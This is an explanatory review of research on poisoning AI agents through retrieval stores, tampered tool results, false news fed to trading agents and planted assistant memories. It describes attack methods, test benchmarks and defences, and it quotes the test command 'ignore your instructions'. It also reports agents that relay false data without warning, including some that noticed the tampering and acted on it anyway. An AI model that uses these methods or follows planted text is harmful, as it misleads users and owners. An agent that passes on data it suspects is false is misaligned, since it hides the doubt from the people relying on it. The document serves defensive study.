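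A planted text that gets past every filter stays in the data store until someone finds and removes it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that it can keep affecting answers across questions and sessions, whether it sits in a file, a graph or an agent's memory. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026), Zhu, Jung and Szyller poisoned even the internal states that some systems save from a model's earlier reasoning and reuse.

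Zhang and colleagues built RAGForensics to trace wrong answers to planted documents. When a user reports a wrong answer, the system repeats the search for that question and gives a language model each retrieved passage along with the reported answer. The model judges whether the passage pushes a reader towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. The system sets aside the passages that do and searches again without them, repeating this until it has a full set of passages that the model judged harmless.

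RAGForensics largely avoids false alarms because it examines only passages that match a reported question. The researchers tested it on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three question sets. It classified at least 97.4% of the passages correctly, wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of honest ones and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. When the researchers disguised the planted texts, for example by also including the correct answer, it missed at most 4.7%.

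Removing the flagged passages can also help distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake. If the system still gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from the model.

However, the method depends on users reporting errors accurately. The judging model doesn't check whether the answer is true, so if someone reports a correct answer as wrong, it will probably flag the accurate passages that support it. An attacker could use the feedback button to get accurate documents deleted, so a company would be wise to have a person approve each removal. The method also handles only attacks that aim at a particular answer. It would not help much against the kind of tampering that halved accuracy in the graph experiment, because those errors can't be traced to any one passage.

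The larger difficulty with agents is that someone has to notice the wrong answer first. If a payment agent takes a false account number from the knowledge base, the company may not find out until a supplier asks, weeks later, why it hasn't been paid.

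## Tools that return plausible wrong answers

An attacker can mislead an agent by altering a tool result before the agent reads it, even if every row in the database is correct. If a tool crashes, the agent usually gets an error message and can try something else, but an altered result looks like any other.

Ordinary bugs can have the same effect. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tool collection ToolUniverse, notes that such a failure isn't always the tool's fault, because it may arise anywhere in the software between the tool and the agent.

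Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave language models a deliberately faulty calculator in *Tools Fail*, an early study of the problem. The models often accepted wrong answers, though a short warning in the prompt helped the models notice them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares this work with later studies and concludes that failures without an error message are the hardest for agents to handle.

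### How ToxicBench alters a result

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a test for agents that analyse data. Each task has a question and one or more small tables on subjects such as sales, advertising campaigns or clinics. A program placed between the agent and its tools runs each tool properly, then changes the result before passing it to the agent. The program does not change the table, so the agent can still find the right answer there. The altered result contains no instructions, so the test measures how agents handle false data.

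In one example, the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. In the table, that is Store B, with $450,000, but the agent receives "Store A" with the same amount. The amount is real, so it will pass any check that revenue is positive or within the usual range. To find the error, the agent has to look at the row that connects the amount to a store.

Some other alterations change numbers. The program may multiply a total by some factor, flip a sign so that growth looks like decline, ignore a filter, use the wrong unit or divide by the wrong denominator. For instance, an advert's conversion rate will look far too low if the program divides sales by the number of people who saw the advert instead of the number who clicked on it.

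Other alterations change what the data appears to mean. The program can swap the labels of the treatment and control groups in a trial, supply an outdated description of a column, or return only evidence that supports the wrong conclusion.

### Adopting a wrong answer before or after a check

Tao and Yin examined the steps of every run in which the agent received an altered result, because a wrong final answer doesn't show whether the agent checked the result before accepting it. They call it "blind compliance" when the agent adopts the wrong answer without checking it or pointing out a problem, and "validated poison adoption" when it adopts the wrong answer after a check.

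An agent has checked a result only if it has obtained new evidence, for example by rereading the rows or repeating the calculation. Writing that the result is "verified" isn't enough. But the new evidence may be false too, so an agent can make a real check and still adopt the wrong answer. More checking would help an agent that accepts results blindly, but an agent that keeps checking against false evidence needs a better source.

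### How often agents accepted the altered results

Tao and Yin ran an OpenAI GPT model on 118 tasks in three software frameworks for building agents. The share of tasks solved fell from 99% to 67% in LangGraph, from 98% to 59% in smolagents and from 92% to 66% in AutoGen.

Some runs were unaffected because the agent never called a tool whose result the program could alter. Among the runs that did receive an altered result, the agent adopted the wrong answer without checking it in 38% with LangGraph, 53% with smolagents and 27% with AutoGen, or about 38, 46 and 27 runs. The number of solved tasks fell by about 38, 46 and 31, so unchecked adoption is common enough to explain nearly all of the drop.

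The researchers also compared three models on 34 tasks with altered numbers and 24 with altered meanings. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved, averaged over the three frameworks.

| Model | Numbers, true results | Numbers, altered results | Meanings, true results | Meanings, altered results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% | 49% | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 78% | 94% | 85% |
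| Qwen3.6-35B | 86% | 53% | 100% | 67% |

Claude did best even though it received altered results slightly more often than the other two. But the comparison is only weak evidence about the companies' best models, because GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, Qwen ran with its extended reasoning switched off, and stronger models have come out since.

Agents accepted a wrongly scaled total without checking it in 62% of affected runs, although they could have found the error by re-adding a few rows. Swapping column meanings had little effect, and agents still solved 96% of those tasks.

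The tables are synthetic and tiny, with at most 12 rows in the number tasks, and the tampering is simulated. The researchers flagged 204 of the 3,319 recorded alterations as faulty because the sign-flipping code had changed the first number it found instead of the answer. They left sign flips out of the comparison between kinds of alteration. Excluding the faulty cases raises the rates of unchecked adoption slightly. The automatic scoring seems reliable, since two human graders agreed with it on 192 of 200 runs. The drop of 26 to 39 percentage points is decent evidence that agents accept false results readily, but not of how often they would do so in a real company, with bigger tables and several sources.

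### Newer models and other tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found much the same with other tools. They tested 14 models with a web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. When a tool returned a plausible false result, the agents adopted it 68% of the time for the search, 40% for the summaries and 36% for the code.

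An agent that can't answer a question on its own has little choice but to rely on its search tool, so a fairer measure is how often a false result replaced an answer the model had got right without the tool. This happened 56% of the time with search, 27% with summaries and 34% with code. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without the tool, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving altered search results.

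The researchers repeated the search test on a smaller set of questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted about half of the plausible false results and abandoned 33 to 40% of the answers they had got right on their own. Better models seem only somewhat less vulnerable.

When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for Germany's chancellor, the original 14 models still repeated it about 13% of the time. The agents were also much more likely to adopt a false calculation if it came from the code tool than if the user supplied the same output, which suggests that they trust the tool itself and don't just find the number convincing.

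Some agents often made more tool calls when the results were false, and their written reasoning sometimes questioned a result or even contained the right answer. They still gave the user the false answer, rarely with a warning. Monitoring an agent's reasoning and repeated calls, as well as its final answers, may therefore help an operator catch tampering. Instructing agents to verify results also made them accept false results less often with all three tools, while their accuracy with true results stayed about the same.

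### A second attempt, an instruction to verify and a checklist

An obvious remedy is to have the agent do the task again. Tao and Yin compared three ways of rerunning the same 118 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. In all three, the second run's answer counted as the final one.

- In a plain retry, the agent starts again without seeing its first answer.
- With an instruction to verify, the second run receives the first answer as an untrusted claim and has to check it against the source data.
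- With a checklist, both runs also get a list of things to consider, such as units, denominators, dates and which name belongs to which value, and the second run has to make a new tool call.

On the tasks with altered results, a single run solved 89%, the instruction to verify 90%, the checklist 97% and the plain retry 100%.

Asking an agent to verify its work can still be useful. The automatic scoring seems to have missed some correct answers that followed this instruction. On 20 tasks graded by people, the score with this instruction rose from 80% to 100%, the same as for the plain retry. The checklist also helped in individual cases. In one task, the tool returned the treatment group's value under the label "control", and an agent without the checklist repeated the mistake. An agent with the checklist rechecked the rows and corrected it.

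The plain retry did so well mainly because the program altered only one result per task. The second run could therefore usually read unaltered data, whether or not it had been told to verify anything. Altering a single result is a fair model of a brief software fault, but an attacker who controls a price feed has no reason to stop altering data after the first query.

The second run also takes time. A single run averaged 17 seconds, while the three methods with two runs averaged 34 to 40 seconds.

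### Why a retry needs clean evidence

To test this explanation, Tao and Yin gave Claude Haiku 4.5 24 questions about public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle hire. The tool's first answer was 25% too high or too low, and the agent got every question wrong. It then tried each question again, either from scratch or by reviewing its earlier work, and received a new tool result that was either true or altered. The researchers ran each version twice per question, making 48 attempts per version.

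| Second attempt | New result true | New result altered |
|---|---|---|
| Retry from scratch | 48 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |
| Review of earlier work | 47 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |

So the outcome depended almost entirely on the new evidence. The agent could have avoided the false figures, because the program altered only the answer to one query. If the average was false, for instance, the agent could still have calculated it from the sum and the count. The prompt also included a warning that tool results might be inaccurate. But the agent did not successfully run a different query in any of the 96 attempts with altered results.

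In a larger experiment, the program could also alter later results, with a probability between 25% and 100% each time. Across 1,572 runs using the three methods above, agents adopted a wrong answer after a check in 101 cases. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned altered data. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but the researchers could automatically match only one of those to the right answer. There is little sign that agents ignored good evidence, since they mostly had none.

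As with the power grid's meters, rechecking a result helps only if the check uses data the attacker hasn't altered. After a brief fault, the agent can call the tool again, but if an attacker controls the tool's results, the agent needs a different tool or the original rows. ToxicBench doesn't cover attacks on the rows themselves, because its tables are always correct.

### Making the check compulsory

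Agents often don't check tool results even when they can. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave 31 maths problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and corrupted at most one tool result in each attempt. Without any extra check, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for Haiku and to 81% for Sonnet. When the software required an extra check before accepting the answer, both models solved every problem.

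Optional checks helped much less. The researchers offered the agents either a fresh copy of the model as a reviewer or a tool that checked the result by a different mathematical method. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%. The agents called the reviewer in only 7 of 54 attempts and the checking tool in 19 of 55. When they did use a check, the final answer was correct in all but one attempt. But they may have asked for help mainly when the error was easy to spot, so the checks might work less well if they were required every time.

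The compulsory check caused few false alarms. Each model wrongly distrusted a true result in one of 31 problems, and this didn't change its final score. But the perfect scores overstate how well an agent would do under attack. In 11 of the 55 attempts with the compulsory check, the agent repeated the same call and received the true answer. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool, whereas a payment agent needs one to find today's exchange rate.

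### Automatic checks on tool results

Software can also inspect a tool's result before the agent reads it. This works best for errors that break a clear rule, such as a missing field or a negative price. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested one such detector on faults copied from real production incidents. The detector caught 25 of 30 faults that a rule about structured values could describe, but only 6 of 27 that lay inside plausible text. It would probably miss a result that had "Store A" in place of "Store B", since both are valid store names.

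In *RITE* (2026), a test for shopping agents, a tool may return a nearly identical product, a changed customer attribute or an out-of-date value, all in the correct format. To catch these errors, the software must have the right value or at least another source to compare with.

Operators also cannot rely on task completion to show that the data was correct. In the *Outcome Monitors* tests, false values spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still counted as successful.

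### Financial agents that checked themselves

In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) studied tampering over longer conversations. Seven models advised ten investors over 23 turns each, using tools that supplied stock data and news. The researchers ran every conversation once with true data and once with altered data. The altered version reversed the stocks' risk scores, so speculative stocks looked safe and safe ones looked risky. It also changed other figures to match, added a very risky fund disguised as a safe one, and included misleading headlines.

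With altered data, the agents recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the investor in 65 to 93% of turns, compared with 46 to 78% with true data. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tampering raised the share from 78% to 93%. The shares were high even with true data, partly because the agents had only ten stocks to choose from and one unsuitable stock on a shortlist was enough to count.

The usual quality score for recommendations hardly changed, because it measures how well the stocks are ranked, not whether they suit the investor. For Claude, it was 0.74 with true data and 0.72 with altered data. A company that monitored only this score would have missed the problem. None of the agents explicitly questioned the reliability of the data in the 1,563 turns with altered data. Claude did notice in about five of its 230 turns that the risk scores looked reversed, but it used them anyway.

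The researchers tried several checks. One compared each stock's risk score with the score from the turn before. It caught nothing when the tampering was constant, because the false scores never changed. A comparison with a trusted list of scores flagged every altered turn when it allowed a difference of one point on the five-point scale. An attacker could get around it by changing scores by only one point and making smaller changes to the other figures. In a test with Claude, this still shifted the recommendations 61% as much as the full attack. The list also didn't help against false headlines, which contain no score to compare and can lead trading agents into losing positions.

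*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the paper that covers eight models, also tests whether agents can catch the tampering themselves. Asking the agent to verify its own advice failed because it read the same altered data again. A check against what the model had learned in training detected tampering much better, flagging 99 to 100% of altered turns on a leading model. But the agent identified the tampering and made the recommendation anyway, so its advice was no more suitable than before.

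This is a stronger objection to self-checking than the failed retries, because here the warning was right and the agent still followed the false data. The researchers recommend checking suitability against a data source that the agent can't influence. It also seems unwise to leave the response to the agent. If a payment agent receives an exchange rate that differs too much from an independent one, the payment software could hold the transfer until a person reviews it, whatever the agent decides. This would delay some genuine payments, so the company would have to choose a threshold that keeps delays tolerable but still catches errors large enough to matter.

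## False news and altered prices fed to trading agents

On 23 April 2013, hackers known as the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted "Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The report was false, but the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Prices soon recovered.

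It is less clear how much of the selling was automatic. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a review of trading agents, Wang and Saxena (2026) attributed the fall to automated systems that acted on one unverified headline. A month later, in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), they acknowledged that they knew of no published estimate of how many automated readers there were.

Language models now make some of these trading decisions. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and by September it had reported more than 150,000 connected accounts.

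### False reports work better than commands

For *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent receives a stock's price, some technical indicators (figures computed from past prices), its own position and a block of news. Its standing instructions are to follow price trends, and it answers with an order to buy, sell or hold. The researchers added one planted item to the news and recorded whether the action or the number of shares changed. They collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Without a planted item, none of 150 repeated decisions changed, so chance explains little of the effect.

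In the main comparison, false or slanted information changed 62% of 3,750 decisions, while commands to the agent, such as "ignore your instructions," changed 14% of 3,000.

| Planted item | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false event | 79% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| A claim that several sources agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A vague claim about investors' mood | 51% |
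| Commands, all kinds | 14% |

Two of the false events, a chief executive's arrest and a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision on every stock every time.

According to Wang and Saxena, false news works better than a command to ignore the agent's rules because the command conflicts with those rules. The rules tell the agent to treat news as evidence and act on it, so an agent that reads a false report of an arrest can follow them all and still make the trade the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues found something similar in knowledge bases, where planted facts worked better than planted instructions.

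The real gap may be smaller. Some commands tried to misuse tools the agent didn't have, and excluding them raises the figure for commands to 16%. The one-sided evidence came with an instruction to decide on that evidence alone, so it wasn't purely false data. The commands were also fairly crude. Wang and Saxena's review cites more adaptive attacks that succeeded in 63% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro, though not in trading. Strict trading rules seem to stop simple commands, but this doesn't show that they would stop adaptive prompt injections.

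The fake indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would have bought, probably because the real indicators already supported buying.

Wording also made a large difference. When the researchers removed the named source or the urgent phrasing from the report of the arrest, it no longer influenced the agent, although the claim was the same. The agent seems to respond to signs of credibility without verifying them. This result comes from a handful of runs on one stock. It doesn't suggest a useful filter either, because real breaking news also has named sources and urgent phrasing.

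In most of these tests, a marker identified the planted item as adversarial, which should have made the attack harder. With the marker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision. When the researchers presented the same items as ordinary headlines, it changed 46% of its decisions, and three small models from OpenAI and Google changed 60 to 72%. These tests used the dozen most effective items, so the average item would change fewer decisions. GPT-5, a larger reasoning model, changed 45% of its decisions under five strong attacks, about as many as the older GPT-4o. Stronger models have come out since, but Wang and Saxena expect traders to prefer cheap, fast ones.

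### Why a fixed-procedure agent looked robust

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, replayed one month of prices for about 100 US stocks to two kinds of agent, each starting with $5,000. One chose its own tools and steps, and the other followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and order placement. The researchers fed both agents invented crises and breakthroughs through their news and social-media sources, without altering the prices.

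The flexible agent earned 7.8% without the extra news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with false news. The fixed-procedure agent earned 5.8% with false news, and its portfolio never fell more than 1% below an earlier peak.

This agent also reacted to the invented crash and rebound, but its procedure kept only about 27% of its money in stocks on average, and at most 19% in any one stock, which limited the damage a bad decision could do. Yan and colleagues conclude that these constraints made the agent look robust even though the false story still drove its decisions.

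Even the modest effect on its return is doubtful. The researchers describe 5.8% as close to the agent's normal result, but they don't report its return with genuine news. Elsewhere in the paper, it earns only 0.9% without any attack, so either the runs aren't comparable or the false news happened to help.

The constraints also stop working if the agent receives false data about its holdings. In another test, the researchers altered this data to always show that the agent owned some of a stock. The agent kept selling shares it no longer had, which the simulation allowed, and lost 61% of its money.

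### Altered prices

An attacker can also alter the price data a trading program receives. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) demonstrated this on programs that predate language models. Someone able to alter the data stream could control a program's trades in real time, using changes small enough to avoid detection.

Yan and colleagues made much cruder changes. They connected the flexible agent to a fake tool server that behaved normally until a set date and then showed Microsoft and Apple shares down about 60%. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the apparent bargain. The next day the false prices rebounded, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it did nothing, because it reasoned as if it still held the Apple shares it had sold.

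A rule that holds orders after an extreme price move would catch a change this large, but it would probably miss the small changes in the 2020 study.

### Changed trades don't always lose money

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fed false news every day to an agent that traded Bitcoin over 60 days in March and April 2023. Their system changed small details in real news stories, such as a figure or a cause, and favoured the kinds of change that had already altered the agent's decisions.

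The attack changed 16 of the 60 decisions (26.7%). The original paper reports that 69% of the news items the agent retrieved were false, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, gives the 69% as the share of false items that reached a decision. The result is a little reassuring, since the agent made the same decision nearly three quarters of the time even though most of its news was false.

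The attack also changed the agent's standing instructions, for example to make it overconfident. Someone who can only publish news couldn't do that. Without the altered instructions, the attack changed 23.3% of decisions.

The agent's return fell only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three attacks that changed fewer decisions raised it to between 40% and 53%. When Wang and Saxena fed false good news for two months to their agent, which was trading with $10,000 of its own money, it ended with about $1,300 more on average than it did without the attack. Most of that gain came from one stock that happened to rise. An owner who looked only at profits would have seen nothing wrong, even though the attacker had chosen the trades.

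In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines in ways a person wouldn't see, by swapping in look-alike letters or adding hidden text. They tested nine language models that rated the tone of news for a trading system, which combined the ratings with a price forecast. According to Ren and colleagues, one day of altered headlines cut annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and 17.70 at worst.

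Software can flag a headline that mixes alphabets or contains text that doesn't appear on screen. The false reports in *Fake News, Real Crashes* were ordinary sentences, so this kind of check would not flag them.

### What it costs to wait for a second source

The obvious defence against a false story is to wait until another outlet confirms it, and some models already do this. Wang and Saxena's review describes how three newer models reacted to four real hoaxes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions when shown the AP tweet and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, nearly always on the grounds that the item needed confirmation. But it sold everything after a fake press release modelled on the one that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes in 2000.

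Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in only 28% of cases after reading the original AP tweet, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", the model sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently recognised the famous tweet from its training data, which won't help it against a new hoax.

Confirmation takes time, and Wang and Saxena estimate that the advantage from a piece of news lasts only seconds to minutes. Elaborate agents are already slow. TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration, longer than the AP tweet took to wipe out $136 billion. Further checks would add to the delay, although neither of their papers measures how much profit would be lost. A fund that trades on headlines could lose most of its profit, while someone saving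 for retirement would probably lose very little by waiting an hour.

Reacting quickly can be a disadvantage. The review includes a simulated market in which agents copy the decisions measured in real models. When true bad news cut a stock's value by 8%, 400 agents sold so heavily that the price fell about 10% below the new value. The agents' owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept the stock.

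### When outlets copy one another

A second report of a story adds little evidence if both reports come from the same source. In the simulated market, a false headline pushed the price down by at least 5% in every run with 400 agents. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started, because it compares the price with a recent average, and that average was falling too. Requiring a second source removed the effect, because the false headline had only one. But if the check failed for a random half of the agents, as it might when another outlet copies the story, 88% of runs still crashed. Real copying could be worse, because a copied story would reach every agent that relies on the second outlet.

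Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested how the effect of false news changes with the number of false articles. They used systems built on small open models that read news and estimate the probability of future events, such as a company's insolvency. These systems don't trade, but they depend on news much as trading agents do. Lu and Zhang added invented articles to a collection of 17.4 million real ones and counted how many forecasts crossed 50% to the attacker's side. One false article per question moved 56% of forecasts across, and five moved 69 to 73%. Part of this effect comes from adding any relevant articles, since five neutral ones moved 17 to 32%.

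Lu and Zhang also adapted RobustRAG's method, making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median. One false article then had almost no effect, but five still moved 40 to 52% of forecasts.

An approved list of publishers stopped false articles from unknown outlets, but it failed once the researchers labelled the same articles with approved names. The label had no effect on the forecasting systems. Lu and Zhang tested this by swapping one publisher's label for another. Wang and Saxena found that a false report stops working without a named source, but they removed the attribution from the text itself, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

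Signing news items would make publishers' names harder to fake, but the AP tweet came from AP's own account. Wang and Saxena note in their review that checking the source's name would probably not have caught any of the four hoaxes, which arrived through a hijacked account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

Having several agents discuss the same feed does not help much either. Wang and Saxena had three agents debate before a fourth placed the trade, and planted items changed 74% of decisions, compared with 75% for a single agent. When the three reported separately to an agent that compared their assessments, the rate fell to 9%. One of the three assessed price indicators, so the comparing agent had evidence besides the story. The test covered only eight stocks and one planted item of each kind.

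### Missing checks and missing records

Published designs for trading agents rarely record where a news item came from or require a second source. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs, and none of the papers describes either check. Eight of the designs have partial safeguards, mostly voting or debate between agents. Wang and Saxena rated only what each paper describes, so a running system may do more.

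Seven of the designs have public code, and none of that code limits losses or position size independently of the language model. If someone connects such an agent to a brokerage account, one convincing false story could put the whole account at risk.

No run of the simulated market crashed when limits were placed outside the model, even when the check on sources failed for half the agents. The simulation froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, capped each agent's position and halted any agent that had lost more than 3%. When the loss limit instead sold the agent's shares automatically, each wave of sales triggered the next, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

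If false news gets through, the firm may have trouble tracing which trades it affected. Ren and colleagues checked studies for five records that a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trade: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human approval. No study kept more than three. Researchers often control what data an agent could have seen, but they rarely record which items a decision used and where they came from.

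Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. An agent reads an altered headline announcing an upgrade for Nvidia and stores the view that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares two days later and buys more two days after that. A loss on the ninth day prompts a review. A change log could help preserve a record of each decision's inputs. Without that record, the reviewer has only the agent's own explanation and may never trace the loss back to the headline.

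### From simulated trading to real markets

All the experiments with trading agents took place in replayed or simulated markets. This matters little for the basic claim that false news changes an agent's decisions, because the agent would read the same kind of text in a live market, and several teams found the effect with different models.

The evidence about losses is weaker. In a replay, the agent's orders don't move the price, and Yan and colleagues charged no trading fees. Over a single month or 60 decisions on Bitcoin, an agent can easily make or lose money by luck. The models may also remember what happened in the market during the test period. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which trading agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by 51 to 62% when the test period came after the model's training data ended. An attack that seems to lower an agent's return by several points may therefore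 be reducing profits that the agent would never have made in live trading.

Claims about crashes also depend on assumptions about how deep the market is and how alike the agents are. In the simulated market, 200 agents were enough to cause a crash in about nine runs out of ten, but that market was only about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock. With five times the depth, a crash took about 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena point out in their review that this is roughly 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but all of those agents would have to trade the same stock and make the same decisions, as if they were one model.

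The likelihood of a crash also depended on when the agents acted. When each simulated agent made a decision every four minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in every run. When the researchers gave the agents different intervals, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. A false headline could plausibly cause a short crash in a thinly traded stock if enough similar agents held it. The simulations can't show how many real agents hold the same stock and read the same news.

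## Planted memories that steer later advice

In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that companies were trying to advertise through the memories of AI assistants, a practice Microsoft calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Over a 60-day period, the researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. Each prompt was an instruction to remember something favourable about the company, usually that it was a trusted source. The companies hid the prompts behind share links and buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The companies included health services, financial blogs, recipe sites and a security vendor, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them.

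It takes little skill. Free tools generate the buttons, and their makers market them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

### From a click to a recommendation

Most major assistants can take a prompt from a web address, so a link can open the assistant with text already in the input box. The companies used this feature as follows:

1. A reader clicks the button on a blog post or in an email.
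2. The reader's assistant opens with a prompt already filled in. It asks for a summary of the page, and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations.
3. The assistant summarises the page and may save the second request as a memory.
4. Weeks later, the reader asks for advice in the company's field. The assistant loads the memory, treats it as the reader's own preference and may favour the company.

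In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief asks an assistant to compare cloud providers and signs a contract worth millions on its advice, having long forgotten the click that planted the memory. The attack begins as a prompt injection, but the memory it leaves may be a simple claim. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy. Companies also write web pages to influence AI answers, but an assistant has to find those pages each time, while a planted memory is already stored.

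The 50 prompts Microsoft counted are good evidence that companies want to plant memories, but only weak evidence that it works. Microsoft didn't report how often an assistant saved the memory, how often a saved memory changed a recommendation, or whether anyone bought anything because of one. It says the effects varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

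### Written, retrieved and acted on

A planted memory affects a later task only if the agent saves it, a later search retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. If each step succeeded half the time, the memory would affect one later task in eight.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures each step separately. The researchers built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The agent carries nothing from one task to the next except what its memory system retrieves. In the main tests, the researchers planted one instruction in a tool result during the first task and did not intervene again. The instruction was meant to change what the agent did in later tasks, such as making it recommend a certain hotel or send $10 to a certain account.

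They tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows results for the 93 sequences that kept to one kind of work, when the instruction was plainly worded. The first column of figures gives a share of sequences, and the others give shares of later tasks.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on, once retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% |
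| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For A-MEM, 0.90 × 0.23 is about 0.21. Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, so the later steps limited the damage. Even when the system retrieved the instruction, the agent ignored it in at least three quarters of tasks.

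However, an agent does many tasks, and one wrong payment may be enough to cause harm. The instruction took effect at least once in 15% of sequences with Mem0 and in 46% with A-MEM.

The researchers also used a second model to improve the instruction over several practice rounds. The share of later tasks affected by the tuned text ranged from 9% with Graphiti to 46% with Letta. Letta retrieved the tuned text only slightly more often than the plain text, but the agent acted on it 64% of the time, compared with 24% for the plain text.

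### Why the memory systems differ

Mem0 loses some planted text during storage, because it keeps only the facts that a model extracts from each session. Graphiti loses more of it during retrieval, because it stores whole sessions but returns short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the planted instruction word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it.

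A-MEM searches notes that can contain much of the original session. Memora follows links from the facts it finds back to the sessions they came from, so retrieving a harmless fact can also retrieve planted text. Letta has a small core memory that it supplies for every task. In long sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the planted text still affected about 15% of Letta's tasks more than 30 tasks later, while its effect faded in the other systems.

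These explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't show how much any single design choice matters, because it compared complete systems, each with its own limit on how much it retrieves.

A well-used memory offers some protection. In 31 mixed sequences, the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations. The planted text then affected 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, 4.7% with A-MEM, 2.6% with Mem0, 1.5% with Graphiti and none with Letta. Part of this drop comes from mixing different kinds of work, which had already weakened the attack, but the older conversations also contributed by competing with the planted text for retrieval. The older conversations cut Letta's retrieval rate from 56% to 8%, perhaps because they influenced what Letta put in its core memory.

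The low averages considerably understate the risk. With Memora, the planted text took effect at least once in 45% of those sequences.

Agents can also copy planted text into other memories. An agent that follows a stored instruction may save a record of doing so, which then includes the instruction. In the tests with plain text, 18 to 40% of the tasks that retrieved planted text got at least some of it from a memory the system had written or changed later. Deleting the original entry would have left those copies in place.

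### When the later question is on the same subject

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning. A document or web page causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand of drink. The memory has no effect until a relevant question comes up.

The researchers tested six models on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, using planted text they had tuned by trial and error. When the model decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the memories meant to change how an assistant converses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64%. For memories meant to change how an assistant uses its tools, Claude stored only 6.5%, while the other models stored 67 to 97%. Letting a separate program decide what to save usually lowered the rates, though not to a safe level.

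The researchers then put false memories into the store and began new conversations. A program that selects relevant memories retrieved the false one 90 to 98% of the time for related questions and 3 to 18% of the time for unrelated ones. When the program retrieved a false memory for a related question, the models acted on it in 42 to 89% of cases.

Across all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related tool tasks. It succeeded in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

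Part of the gap between these results and MemoryDojo's is probably due to how relevant the planted memory is to the later task, since MemoryDojo's results are averages over all later tasks. An advertiser only needs to influence related questions. A cloud provider, for example, only needs to affect the answer when someone asks which cloud provider to choose, so the figures for related questions seem closer to the cases Microsoft found.

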